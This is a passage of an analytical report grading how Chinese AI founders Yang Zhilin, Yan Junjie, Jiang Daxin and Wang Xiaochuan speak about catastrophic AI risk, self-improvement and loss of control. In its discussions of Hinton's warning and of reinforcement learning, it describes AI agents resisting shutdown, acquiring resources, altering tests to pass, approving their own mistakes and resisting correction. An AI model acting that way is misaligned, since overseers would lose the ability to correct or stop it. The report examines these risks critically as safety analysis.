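His plan would still weaken the human role that the IDAIS line depends on. The line requires human help as well as approval, but Yang told Overseas Unicorn, when Moonshot had about 80 employees, that building AGI would not take many people, partly because the models would improve themselves. Approval also means less when the people giving it have read only a small fraction of what the model learned from. In mathematics they can rely on the check in step 2, but Yang said that mathematics and code were the easier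 cases and that there was no complete solution for general problems. Outside those fields, another model would probably have to do the checking, and the people approving would be trusting two systems they could not fully inspect.

The energy argument has a similar side effect, since a process that runs in many places would be harder to stop than a single cluster, which people can shut down by cutting its power. Yang brought up distribution to solve a supply problem, and nothing in the interview suggests that he considered shutdown. The passage is grade 0 because he named no danger in it.

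### What he said when asked directly

Zhang's questions are the best test of Yang's views on risk, because they gave him an opening that his other interviewers mostly did not.

The first concerned Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had repeatedly called for attention to AI safety. Yang said this concern showed that Hinton had enormous confidence in how far the technology would advance, and that he was the opposite of Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner whose doubts about language models they had just discussed. Hinton warns both that AI will become extremely capable and that people may fail to keep it under control. Yang agreed with the first point and did not address the second. Zhang did not press him and next asked about hallucination.

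The second question came after Yang predicted that the most successful AGI company would be bigger than any company today. Zhang asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he ended up running that empire. "Thinking about this now is lacking some preconditions," Yang said. He added that Moonshot was willing to work with different parts of society and to put more safety measures into its models.

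He may have meant only that he was not running an empire, which was true, since his company was a year old. If he meant that the technology was too far off, the answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. He had already told Zhang that within three years, or by early 2027, there would be AGI "to some degree", and that AI would do much of people's present work, perhaps better than they did. A company that expects AGI so soon has reason to decide now what protection would involve, because testing methods and rules for stopping a release take time to develop. The remark is grade 1 because it mentions safety measures, though it does not specify them.

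Near the end, Zhang asked Yang what he would least like to see if AGI kept developing in this way. Yang said he was fairly optimistic, and that AGI could help human civilization reach its next stage. This is the most telling of the three answers, because Zhang had asked for a bad outcome and Yang gave a good one. Any kind of bad outcome would have answered the question, so he could have mentioned unemployment, fraud, a monopoly or a war without bringing up extinction. He never said, however, that a catastrophe was impossible.

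Elsewhere in the interview he spoke more candidly about failure, accepting that the company might not succeed. He compared its work to building a rocket, with daily discussions about which fuel would make it faster and how to keep it from exploding. The explosion was a metaphor for business failure. He also argued against publishing a leading model for others to download. Safety researchers have strong views on this question because nobody can recall a model once it is public, but his reason was the commercial one that a company in the lead would gain nothing by giving its advantage away. Moonshot has since released its main models with open weights.

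In November a reporter asked Yang how he saw the competition with Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Yang said he preferred to think about users, and that AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it. He was politely declining to attack a competitor at a product launch, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on risk. Taken literally, it implies that a developer's care makes no difference to whether AGI turns out well, while people who worry about loss of control think it makes most of the difference.

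### Later remarks

Yang's optimism became more philosophical after 2024. In February 2024 he compared his work to driving towards a range of snow-capped mountains without knowing what lay inside. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* quotes him returning to the image about a year later, when he said he did not know whether the mountain had an end, but "I hope it has no end." He was reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, and thought two of its ideas were worth carving in stone, that problems are inevitable and that they can be solved.

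The newsletter also reports that Yang expected capabilities to arrive a piece at a time. He compared AI to the steam engine, whose mechanics advanced quickly while the economy took a century to reorganize around it. Gradual change is reassuring if it gives people time to notice trouble and respond. But the comparison does not fit his own goal very well, because steam engines did not design their successors, and he had wanted AI to be improving without human data within two or three years.

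The clearest sign of change in Yang's statements is his keynote at the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026, which ChinaTalk translated. He brought up fear of AI himself and argued that it should not stop progress, whereas in 2024 he had touched on the subject only when an interviewer raised it. He also conceded more than he would have by saying he was optimistic, because he allowed that the fear may have some basis. But he was still arguing for continuing, and he did not name a harm or a condition under which he would stop, so the statement cannot be placed on the scale.

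His interview with China Daily at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, probably took place a few months later. China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reports that Moonshot was looking for ways to overhaul the core architecture of large models, and that Yang saw Chinese firms increasingly driving structural change in AI. These remarks are grade 0 and fit the priorities he set out in 2024.

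### Indifference or confidence in engineering

A critic could make a strong case that Yang is indifferent to catastrophic risk. In 2024 he described a route to AI that improves itself and expected to get there within about three years. Zhang gave him three chances to say what could go wrong, and he used none of them, though a founder who took the danger seriously would surely have had an example ready. His list of milestones did not include control, and the only protection he proposed was more safety measures, which he did not specify.

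The more generous reading is that Yang sees safety as another engineering problem, which he expects to solve when it becomes pressing. He talks about other problems in the same way. He said scaling would fix hallucination, synthetic data would relieve the energy shortage, and a more general way of representing the world would answer LeCun's objections. He put the chance that the scaling law would prove a dead end at about zero. Someone who reasons like this can be sincere about safety and still see no need to discuss it separately. The lines from Deutsch fit this reading too, including the first half, which says that trouble will come.

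The second reading is a better account of how he thinks, and it explains his silence without assuming that he doesn't care. But it assumes he would approach loss of control the way he approached hallucination and energy, and he did not discuss loss of control in any of the 2024 conversations. He explained in some detail how a model would generate its data, but never how anyone would check the resulting model.

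The habit of solving problems by engineering may also not work for loss of control. When a chatbot invents a fact, somebody notices, the developer collects better examples, and the next version makes the mistake less often. All of the progress Yang pointed to came from repeating that cycle. Losing control of a system could end the cycle, because developers could not retrain a system that resists correction. Someone who expects to solve the problem by engineering has to show that the work can be finished before the first serious failure, or that people could recover from one.

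## What did Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Jiang Daxin of StepFun say?

Yan Junjie, the founder and chief executive of MiniMax, and Geoffrey Hinton gave keynote speeches at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Hinton warned that people might be unable to switch off an AI more intelligent than they are. Yan talked about making AI cheap and available to everyone. MiniMax published an English transcript of his speech, so readers can check what he said and what he left out.

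Chinese-language searches found no remark by Jiang Daxin, the founder and chief executive of StepFun, about the dangers of advanced AI. The searches combined his name and his company's with the words for superintelligence (超级智能), alignment, loss of control and anquan. The table shows what he talked about instead.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | What he said | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Yan, WAIC panel | Better alignment would help lower models' error rates | 2 |
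| May 2025 | Jiang, press interview | "We have no fear"; the path to AGI is clearer than ever | 0 |
| 26 July 2025 | Yan, WAIC opening | AGI will become a reality; companies align models to different goals | 2 |
| 12 September 2025 | Jiang, Bund Summit, Shanghai | Agents will move towards "self-evolution" | 0 |
| January 2026 | Yan, *Global Times* interview | The next breakthrough is AI that does AI research | 0 |
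| 10 July 2026 | Yan, letter to staff | No salary until MiniMax achieves AGI | 0 |
| September 2026 | Jiang, financial media event | Finance models are becoming infrastructure | 0 |
| 3 November 2026 | Yan, *Invest in Progress* podcast | Agents should set their own goals; AGI should not belong to one company or country | 0 |

### Hinton's warning

Hinton had never spoken at a public event in China before, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). He asked what would happen once humans were no longer the most intelligent species, and compared advanced AI to a tiger raised as a pet. The owner has to train the tiger not to attack or be ready to kill it. Hinton thought the second option would fail with a superintelligent system because it would persuade people not to shut it down. He compared human control over such a system to a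 three-year-old setting rules for adults.

*Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025) reports that Hinton also warned that AI agents could develop goals and seek control, and that ordinary safeguards might then be inadequate. The usual argument for this, which doesn't assume malice, is that an agent with a long task is more likely to finish if nobody switches it off and if it has more computers, money and permissions. Training that rewards finished tasks could therefore teach it to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, even though nobody asked for either.

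Hinton doubted that people could rely on an off switch, so he wanted developers to train AI to be good from the start. He proposed an international network of safety institutes to work on this. He said countries would probably refuse to share the techniques that make AI more intelligent but could share those that make it benevolent, since no country wants AI to replace people. If a founder had made this speech, it would be at least grade 3 and would count as a remark on catastrophic risk.

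### "Everyone's AI"

In Zhang Xinyue's account of the ceremony, Yan comes next after Hinton, though others may have spoken between them. According to the transcript from MiniMax (2025), Yan began his speech, "Everyone's AI", by introducing himself as one of China's first doctoral students in deep learning, when Hinton was starting work on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the modern AI boom. He did not mention Hinton again.

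Most of Yan's speech was about usefulness and cost. He said a high-quality video of Labubu, a popular toy character, used to take up to two months and could cost millions, but MiniMax's video model could make one within a day. Users had generated more than 300 million videos with it in six months. The cost of running a leading model had fallen about tenfold in a year, and he expected another tenfold drop within a year or two.

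He also made his clearest statement on AGI, saying "We believe AGI will become a reality" and that it "must serve the many, not the few." TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) quotes a more emphatic version, in which AGI "will definitely be realized". Yan is a little less certain in the transcript, where he goes on to say what would follow "if AGI is achieved". Both versions show that he expected AGI and wanted MiniMax to help build it. He did not define the term.

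Yan said that AI "supported or generated" over 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis. Zhang Xinyue reported that AI generated 70% of the code, which is a stronger claim. A programmer who accepts an occasional suggestion has AI support but still writes most of the program and knows what is in it, so it is unclear from Yan's figure how much of MiniMax's code people had stopped reading.

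Yan came closest to Hinton's subject when he talked about improvement. He said that people face natural limits on how fast they can learn and work, but AI does not, and that as MiniMax's models improve, "they help us build even better models in return." Hinton had made a similar comparison, pointing out that an AI model can copy itself, share what it knows instantly and outlive any person. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the same conference that AI systems would begin to improve themselves within a few years. Schmidt said people had to keep that process under control, while Yan treated it as a gain in efficiency.

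Yan did see a continuing job for people. A year earlier, MiniMax had needed human labellers to supply answers. Now models did the basic labelling, while people supervised at a higher level and taught models how to think. Yang Zhilin had proposed a similar division of labour in 2024. Both approaches have the same weakness, because people check only a small part of what the model learns from. Yan did not say how MiniMax caught errors in the automated labels.

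Yan did not respond to Hinton. The transcript contains nothing about shutdown, control or danger. The word "alignment" appears once, in a passage about competition, where it refers to the qualities that companies want their models to have, so the speech is grade 2.

Yan's omission is more significant than silence at a product launch would be, because Shanghai held the conference together with a high-level meeting on AI governance, and two other speakers, Hinton and Schmidt, talked about keeping AI under control. It is less significant than Yang Zhilin's short answers to Tencent News, because nobody asked Yan a question. Speakers at such ceremonies also usually prepare their texts in advance, so Yan may not have known what Hinton would say.

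### Many owners are not the same as control

Yan did raise one worry about the future of AI, which was whether someone would monopolize it. He thought not, and gave three reasons:

1. Companies train their models for different goals, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination. These reflect each organization's values, so different models will coexist.
2. Advanced applications increasingly use several specialized models together, which makes it harder for one model to dominate.
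3. Open-source models are catching up quickly with closed ones.

TechNode summarized the conclusion as a prediction that no single company was likely to dominate the market. The prediction addressed a concern that other speakers shared that day. Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be a public good and not a tool of technological monopoly. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, worried about a growing divide if a few countries or companies kept AI development to themselves.

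The second reason concerns the number of models rather than who owns them, and one company could own every model in a network. The third is a stronger argument about ownership, since a company that has published a model's parameters cannot take them back from people who downloaded them. But running a large model still takes expensive chips, so many people could have the right to use it while only a few could afford to run it.

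None of the three reasons addresses Hinton's warning. Monopoly is about which people direct AI systems, whereas loss of control is about whether any people can. One company could have a monopoly on the world's advanced AI, and perhaps rule as a tyrant, while still being able to correct or stop every system. People could also lose control without a monopoly, if a hundred companies each owned a system that none of them could correct.

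Spreading ownership could even make an accident more likely. If each advanced system had an independent 1% chance of escaping its owner's control, the probability that at least one of n systems escapes would be 1 − 0.99^n. That is 1% for one system, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred. The 1% is invented, but the probability rises with n for any starting figure between 0% and 100%.

The calculation leaves out that an escape might do less damage in a world with many systems, which supports Yan's view. The other systems could help detect and contain the escaped one, and models trained differently might not share its flaws. If a single system ran everything, its failure could be impossible to reverse. This is probably the best argument for plurality as a safety measure, but it holds only if most systems stay under control and are capable enough to stop the one that doesn't. It also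 requires the systems to have different flaws. Developers often train models on the output of other models or start from the same open model, which makes shared flaws more likely.

Yan did not make this argument. His first reason is in some tension with Hinton's proposal, because Hinton wanted the whole world to share methods of making AI good, while Yan welcomed organizations each pursuing their own values. The two ideas are compatible if models differ in character but all meet a common minimum, such as accepting correction, though Yan did not suggest such a minimum.

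Openness, his third reason, also makes control harder. In 2026, outside developers produced about 300 derived models within two weeks of MiniMax's release of its video model H3, according to TMTPost's *下跌周期中的MinMax*. H3's licence requires companies earning more than US$20 million a year from products that use the model to get written permission, and it limits where people may use it. TMTPost presents these as commercial limits. A licence gives MiniMax grounds to sue someone who misuses the model, but no way to switch off their copy.

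### Yan before and after the keynote

On 4 July 2024, a year before the keynote, Yan appeared on a WAIC panel with Zhang Peng of Zhipu about how large models would create a new value chain, the sequence of businesses that turn a technology into products. Wallstreetcn's *The commercial logic of "price war" for large models is not normal* (2024) focuses mainly on Zhang, who said that price-cutting among model companies would not last and that the next breakthrough would come from models that handle images, sound and touch as well as text. Zhang's remarks don't concern safety, so they are grade 0.

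Yan focused more on model errors. *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* (Sun, 2024) reports that he put the error rate of Chinese models at 60–70%, compared with 30–40% for GPT-4. He wanted to reduce the rate to single digits within six months to a year through more efficient training, new network designs and better alignment. Sun does not say which tasks the percentages refer to.

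Yan treated alignment as a matter of product quality. He grouped it with two engineering methods and gave all three the same purpose, to make models reliable enough to help people with their work.

Yan's remarks in 2026 were more ambitious. In January, shortly after speaking at a symposium chaired by Premier Li, he gave an interview to Yang Shasha of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, published as *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*. Asked about the next breakthrough in large models, he named an "AI researcher" that uses AI to make AI. He said this would involve independent exploration, independent learning and reinforcement learning on a larger scale. He also said some people in the industry expected a disruptive development in 2027. In its subheading, the newspaper presented that development as certain.

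An AI researcher of this kind is one of the systems that worry people like Schmidt. Elsewhere in the interview, Yan said that MiniMax routinely used AI to produce synthetic data while human experts judged its quality and direction. He did not say whether experts would keep this role once AI was doing the research. Yang Shasha asked about company culture, computing power, competition with American firms and a possible investment bubble, but not about safety.

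On 10 July, with MiniMax's shares about 80% below their peak, Yan wrote to his staff that he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI (Shen, 2026, *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*). He also promised shares equal to 4% of the company to long-serving staff over four years, and 1% to a fund for open-source communities (iFeng, 2026, *MiniMax闫俊杰：不再从公司领取薪酬 直到公司实现AGI*). The letter was meant to reassure people after the share price fell, so it is better evidence of his public commitment than of his private expectations. It does show that he still presented AGI as the company's purpose a year after the keynote.

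He finally gave a test for AGI in an interview for *Invest in Progress*, a podcast from the investment trust Scottish Mortgage, released on 3 November. According to TMTPost's *MiniMax怎样实现AGI？*, he said AI would have to develop new theories, and new scientific breakthroughs would have to depend mainly on AI. This is a much higher standard than matching people at most mental work, since very few people produce a new scientific theory. A system that met it would be close to superintelligence, at least in science.

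In the same interview Yan promised to keep releasing open models "until AGI is achieved" (直到AGI实现). He could have meant that MiniMax would stop at that point, or only that openness was a long-term policy. If he meant that MiniMax would stop, the test would make it hard to know when. Scientists would need time to establish that a theory was new and correct, and by then MiniMax might already have published the model that produced it.

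Yan also hoped that AI could set its own goals over long tasks and verify the results itself, and he saw this autonomy as the next step for agents. Hinton had warned about systems that develop goals, though Yan probably meant smaller goals within a user's assignment. An agent told to build a website, for example, might decide to set up a database first. But Hinton's concern also begins with intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Self-verification carries the same risk as Zhipu's GLM-zero, that a model will approve its own mistakes.

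The interviewer, Lawrence Burns, ended by asking what the world would look like if MiniMax succeeded. Yan replied that AGI was too important to belong to any one company, country or organization, and that the people who use and develop models should share in the models' capabilities. He wondered how much humanity's understanding of the universe would change with more intelligence. As in the keynote, his concern was who would have AGI. Burns is a friendly questioner, since Scottish Mortgage owns MiniMax shares. TMTPost's two accounts of the conversation do not mention a question about risk.

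### Jiang Daxin

Jiang's goal was also AGI. In May 2025 he told AsianFin that StepFun would keep developing foundation models because they were crucial to achieving it, according to Zhang Xinyue's *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (2025), which calls the company StepAI. He described a technical route with three parts: combining pre-training with reinforcement learning so that models reason better, building a single model that both understands and generates images, and developing agents that act in the physical world, for example in self-driving cars and humanoid robots.

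Jiang wanted StepFun to build a "world model", a system that can represent its surroundings and predict how they will change. Generating a realistic video of a glass falling off a table, for example, requires some knowledge of how falling glasses behave. Jiang expected that combining visual and spatial intelligence in this way would ultimately lead to AGI. Ben Jiang's *Tencent-backed StepFun aims to stand out in China’s AI race* reports that Jiang Daxin told Tencent's news portal in an interview that this work set StepFun apart from its competitors.

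When Jiang said "We have no fear" in the May interview, he was talking about StepFun's prospects. He went on to say that the path to AGI was clearer than ever and that the company was confident it could build the necessary models. The quote is grade 0 and is not a denial that AI is dangerous, though it could be read as one out of context.

Jiang came closest to discussing superintelligence on 12 September 2025, at an investment forum during the Bund Summit in Shanghai. GMT8Press' *Intelligent entities will present three major development trends in the future* (2025) reported his prediction that agents would work for longer, move from the digital world into the physical one, and progress from learning by experience to "self-evolution". He said that human data was limited and biased, and that AI could not surpass human intelligence by relying on it alone. Agents would instead learn by interacting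 with their environment. TMTPost's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents’ Future* (2025) reported that he also expected agents to handle longer and more complex tasks without human intervention.

Yang Zhilin and Zhipu's Zhang Fan had made the same argument about human data in 2024, and Yan had recommended learning from environments in his keynote seven weeks earlier. In this kind of training, an agent tries something, the environment returns a score, and the developer adjusts the agent to score higher. The agent can discover methods that no person has demonstrated, which is why Jiang thought it could exceed human ability.

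The weakness is that the score usually only approximates what the developer wants. A developer who wants working software might reward an agent for passing tests, which the agent could do by altering them. A person can easily catch that in a short program, but it becomes harder as agents take on longer tasks with less human intervention, both of which Jiang predicted. In the physical world, an agent's mistakes could also injure someone before anyone corrects the score. The short reports of his speech don't mention these problems, and an investment forum was an unlikely place to raise them.

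Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became StepFun's chairman in January 2026 and took charge of strategy, fundraising and the consumer business, while Jiang kept research and daily operations, according to a November 2026 profile on the technology site Huxiu. By early 2026, StepFun's models were in more than 42 million phones from other makers, and that October the company launched its own phone, priced at 3,999 yuan.

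In a September 2026 speech at an event held by two financial news organizations, Jiang said specialized models were becoming shared infrastructure for the finance industry, according to Jiemian's *阶跃星辰姜大昕：金融垂类大模型正从单点应用走向金融AI基础设施共建* (2026). StepFun would send engineers to turn a client's business processes into working systems, and would sell the resulting service as software.

Those remarks are grade 0, and they don't show whether Jiang thinks advanced AI is dangerous. He was speaking to investors, technology reporters and financial firms, and none of the accounts of these appearances describes anyone asking him about the risks.

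## What did Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan say?

Wang Xiaochuan, Baichuan's founder and chief executive, went further than the other four founders in discussing what might come after humanity. He thought AI could succeed humanity or merge with it. In December 2025 he forecast that AGI would arrive by 2030, and that ten years later nobody would be able to tell people and machines apart. In February 2026 he compared AI to a child who is cleverer than its parents, and said he would accept it as a species.

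Both remarks are grade 0 because neither names a danger. The scale is a poor guide here, since a founder who accepts a new species gets the same grade as one who is selling phones. Wang came closer than Yan Junjie or Jiang Daxin to the subject that worries safety researchers, but he did not treat it as a concern.

His forecast for 2040 could mean that machines will become good enough to pass for people, or that people will take machines into their own bodies and minds. In the first case, people and machines are still two groups, and it matters which can overrule the other. In the second, there may be only one group, and it becomes harder to ask who controls whom.

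The comparison with a child comes from Zhongguancun Dialogue · AI New Year's Eve, a programme for the general public from Yangshipin, a platform of the state broadcaster China Media Group. It is therefore weaker evidence of a considered position than a long interview would be. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026) dates the programme to 4 February and describes another of its conversations, about AI agents in business and what young people should know about AI.

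### What he said in 2024

In September 2024, Wang talked about safety at OpenAI in an interview with Tencent News (腾讯新闻), which published an excerpt. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers. The interviewer asked what he knew about OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, and he began his answer with the board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023.

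Wang said OpenAI's board members were intelligent and upright, so there had to be something outsiders had not seen. He inferred that some people inside the company thought Altman was too aggressive and put technical breakthroughs ahead of safety. Wang said some breakthrough technology might be unsafe and Altman did not much mind. About a week before Altman's dismissal, Wang had heard that Noam Brown, a reinforcement learning researcher at OpenAI, was telling friends about a breakthrough. He put the two together and concluded that OpenAI had made progress on reinforcement learning.

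This is grade 1, since Wang mentioned unsafe technology but did not say what it might do. He treated the dispute as a clue to a competitor's research and did not say whether Baichuan faced the same choice between safety and speed. His explanation was also a guess, and there was evidence against it. OpenAI had announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm's review found the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Still, the remark shows that Wang thought sensible people could take the safety of a new AI system seriously enough to remove a chief executive.

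When the interviewer asked why OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, Wang gave only a commercial reason. He said that rivals could train their own models on the reasoning and catch up quickly, so OpenAI was protecting its lead. OpenAI had given competition as one reason, but it had also said that it wanted to be able to monitor the model's unedited reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user.

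Later in the interview, Wang described how he expected AI to reach AGI. He thought that writing code would become a model's core ability within a few years, and that models would use it to solve problems and even to work on their own thinking. A machine would write a program, run it, generate a neural network, and perhaps fuse that network with its own model. He thought AGI would be close once that step was complete.

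This goes beyond what Yang Zhilin described in the same year, which was a model that would write training examples for engineers to use in training its successor. Wang's model would add new parts to itself. Suppose a hospital tests such a model in January, and in March the model writes a network for reading scans and merges it with its own. The January results would no longer describe the model in use, and someone would have to decide whether to test it again before the next patient. The IDAIS scientists wanted explicit human approval for changes of this kind. Wang did not say who would approve them, and he presented the step as progress, so the remark is grade 0.

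Wang was less eager than Yang to do without people in training models. When the interviewer asked whether reproducing o1 would still take human experts, he said yes, because people had to teach the model. He agreed, though, that having a model train against itself would reduce the work.

In the same interview, Wang expressed an early version of the idea behind the child comparison, saying that building large models was in large part "making people" (造人). He reasoned that a model has language, can think and communicate, and learns from humanity's accumulated knowledge and experience, so building one is unlike building a calculator or a car. At the time, the "people" he had in mind were digital employees, above all doctors.

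### The child argument

The comparison is older than Wang's use of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book about intelligent machines *Mind Children*, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for accepting AI as humanity's successor in a talk for WAIC in Shanghai in 2023. Wang offered a comparison and not a proof, but it can be set out as an argument:

1. People make AI and raise it on their own knowledge and experience, as parents raise a child.
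2. Good parents are glad when a child becomes cleverer than they are, and they accept that the child will one day take their place.
3. AI resembles a child in the respects that make the parents' attitude reasonable.
4. So people should be glad if AI becomes cleverer than they are, and accept it if AI takes their place.

Most people would accept the claim about good parents, and the claim about how AI learns is broadly true, but the argument also depends on whether AI resembles a child in the relevant ways. Parents can welcome a child cleverer than they are largely because they helped shape the child's values and because the child's interests overlap with their own. Parents who had neither assurance would be right to be afraid if they knew the child would soon be far stronger than everyone else in the house.

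The alignment problem is whether people can shape an AI system's values in this way. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a survey from Peking University, that the risks of failure grow as systems become more capable. For them, the child's cleverness is a reason to worry more about its upbringing, whereas in the argument it is a reason for pride.

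Human parents also have a great advantage. A baby is born with a capacity for affection, pain and shame that its parents did not have to design, and relatives, teachers and neighbours help raise the child. Some children still grow up cruel, but a cruel adult is usually about as strong as other adults, who can restrain him. An AI system gets its dispositions from training, and developers can run many copies of the same system, so one mistake in training would appear in every copy.

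Wang's account of training adds to the difficulty. He told Tencent News, much as Jiang told investors a year later, that a model needs reinforcement learning to get beyond the human writing it learned from in pre-training. The child may inherit something like human values from that writing, but reinforcement learning, which is supposed to make it cleverer than people, rewards whatever its developers are able to score.

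He compared that later stage to teaching a child. In supervised learning, he said, the teacher shows the child each step. In reinforcement learning, the teacher says only whether the result is right, and the child has to work out the method. He thought this was efficient because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Someone who cannot find the way out of a maze can still see whether a proposed route runs into a wall. But good character is harder to check than a route through a maze, and a teacher who sees only results may reward a child for lies that go unnoticed.

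Wang's team at Baichuan trained a model to write classical poems, including Song dynasty (960–1279) lyrics, which follow strict rules. A program scored each poem on its number of characters, tonal pattern and rhyme. Wang said the model then also began to produce matched parallel phrases (对仗), though nobody had taught it to, and he concluded that the training had activated an ability the model already had. This is some evidence that a model absorbs human culture deeply enough to reproduce parts of it unasked. It also means that training on a few measurable rules brought out behaviour the team had not chosen, which was welcome in a poem but might not be in a system that controls money or machinery. The example is a little shaky, because earlier in the interview Wang had listed parallel phrases among the things the program checked.

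AI systems and people also share fewer interests than children and parents do. Children need the same air, food and peace as their parents, and most want their parents to live. An AI system needs electricity, chips and permission to keep running, and people might want that electricity for themselves or withdraw the permission. Its interests could still match theirs if developers gave it goals that included human welfare, but that would be a result of successful alignment, so it could not be a reason to stop worrying about alignment.

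Wang was speaking only for himself when he said he would accept AI as a species. If AI is humanity's child, people have human children too, and few would praise parents who let their cleverest child take the house from the others. Wang may choose to step aside for AI, but he cannot make that choice for other people's families.

Hinton instead compared people to a three-year-old setting rules for adults. Wang's comparison fits the present better, while people still build and train the systems, and Hinton's suits the period after the systems have overtaken people. Parents start with complete authority over their children and may end up dependent on them. They give up that authority over about two decades, watching how the child uses each new freedom. If Wang was right about 2030 and 2040, people would have about half that time after AGI arrived.

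A merger between people and machines would avoid some of these objections. If the machine is part of the person, its interests are at least partly the person's own, and there is no separate child to fear. But Wang forecasts that people and machines will become indistinguishable a decade after AGI, so for most of that decade they would still be separate, and people would have to control the machines by other means. The machine part would also have to serve the person, and a device in the brain could subtly change its owner's wishes while the owner still felt free.

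Wang could reply that the continuity of civilisation matters more than the continuity of the species. People already care more about their distant ancestors' languages, discoveries and poems than about their anatomy. If machines preserved all of that, added to it and valued it, human civilisation would continue even if humans did not, and insisting that humans carry it on might be mere prejudice. Wang's remark that models learn from what humanity has left behind suggests that he might find this argument attractive, though it is not his own.

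He could add that no generation is guaranteed that its children will share its values. A Confucian scholar from 1700 would probably be appalled by much of modern Chinese life, and few people now think the scholar should have been able to prevent it.

The reply weakens the claim that replacement by AI would be bad simply because the successors were not human. Alignment would still be needed, because a successor that stored every Song lyric but cared about none of them would not be continuing the civilisation. Continuity of civilisation also does nothing for the people alive when the change happens, if the change kills them or takes away their power to decide. The scholar of 1700 was not killed by the change in values, which his descendants made gradually and argued about as they went. With AI the change might be quick and impossible to correct, so people would need good evidence about the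 successor's values before they handed anything over.

Ji and colleagues list four aims that suggest what such evidence would look like. A system should behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions (robustness), people should be able to understand its reasoning (interpretability) and direct it (controllability), and it should behave ethically (ethicality). A supporter of Wang's position could accept all four as conditions for a succession. Wang's comparison would then describe a good outcome that people might work towards, but would give no reason to expect it.

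### Baichuan's turn to medicine

Wang changed Baichuan's direction between his remarks of 2024 and those of 2025 and 2026, so his remarks can be compared over time. When he announced the company in April 2023, the technology site DoNews ran a headline saying he was building a Chinese OpenAI. According to 达摩财经's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026), his slogan was that Baichuan would be one step slower than OpenAI in its ideals and three steps faster in putting AI to use. In July 2024, Baichuan raised 5 billion yuan at a valuation of 20 billion from investors including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent.

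Medicine was part of the plan from early on, but Wang told Tencent News in 2024 that he had not dared to talk about it loudly the year before, because people asked about the business model and the ethics. He also thought reinforcement learning would work well in medicine, since many medical questions have a standard answer, such as which disease explains a set of symptoms or which test to order.

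In March 2025, DoNews reported that Baichuan had stopped training new general models and was putting everything into medicine. Wang cut back the general models in April. Accounts differ on how far he went. 达摩财经 writes that Baichuan gave up investing in large models, while VietTimes writes that it sharply reduced them and closed some industry products, including those for finance. Wang later said the company had spread itself too thin across finance, education and general models, according to 聯合新聞網's *兩岸人物／百川王小川 進擊AI醫療* (2026).

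Nearly all of his co-founders opposed the change, 达摩财经 reports. They objected that the company would give up a large market and find it harder to raise money or list its shares. Hong Tao, who ran the commercial side, had already left in December 2024. Jiao Ke and Chen Weipeng, who led model development, left in March 2025, and Xie Jian followed in July. Ru Liyun, the last of them, had left by July 2026. In these accounts, Wang's reasons and his colleagues' objections both concern money, focus and the market. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Baichuan withdrew from the race to build the most capable general models out of fear of those models.

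| Date | Baichuan at the time | What Wang said | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | General models, with medicine as the main application | OpenAI's board acted over safety; some breakthroughs may be unsafe | 1 |
| September 2024 | The same | AGI will be close once models write networks and merge with them | 0 |
| December 2025 | Medical AI | AGI by 2030; people and machines indistinguishable ten years later | 0 |
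| January 2026 | Medical AI | Baichuan does not replace doctors or cross the red lines on diagnosis and prescription | 1 |
| February 2026 | Medical AI | AI is like a child cleverer than its parents; he would accept it as a species | 0 |

After Baichuan turned to medicine, Wang spoke more boldly about the distant future but made more modest promises about his own product. In 2024 he wanted to make a usable AI doctor, starting with general practice and paediatrics before moving on to the specialties. On 13 January 2026, when he reappeared in public to launch the medical model Baichuan-M3, he said that Baichuan would not replace doctors. It would help patients outside hospital understand their illness, but would not diagnose or prescribe, 聯合新聞網 reports.

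These limits do keep a human doctor responsible for the most important decisions. The remark is still only grade 1, because Chinese rules already reserve diagnosis and prescription for doctors and because the limits apply to a single product. Wang could keep all of them and still welcome a system that rewrites itself.

The company's other measure of safety in 2026 was the hallucination rate. Baichuan reported 3.5% for M3, 2.6% for M3 Plus nine days later, and 3.3% for M4, released in May. The rate matters to patients, but it is not evidence that people could correct a model smarter than themselves.

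Wang was no more willing to describe disaster in these remarks after he turned to medicine. But they are weak evidence about whether leaving the race frees a founder to speak, because they are few and he made them on different kinds of occasion. In 2024 he was explaining a rival's new model to a technology journalist, in January 2026 he was selling a medical product, and in February he was on a festive programme. AI had also advanced a long way in between, which would have given any founder more reason to talk about AGI.

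He also still had commercial reasons for optimism. Baichuan had about 3 billion yuan in the bank in early 2026, and Wang said it might begin the process of listing its shares in 2027. 达摩财经, summarizing his interviews in July 2026, describes plans to earn money from patients, drug companies and hospitals. It also reports his argument that Afu, the health app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, drew on Ant's enormous traffic, while Baichuan relied on technology and wanted its product to win the approval of specialists as well as patients.

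## What statements and pledges on AI risk did the founders and companies sign?

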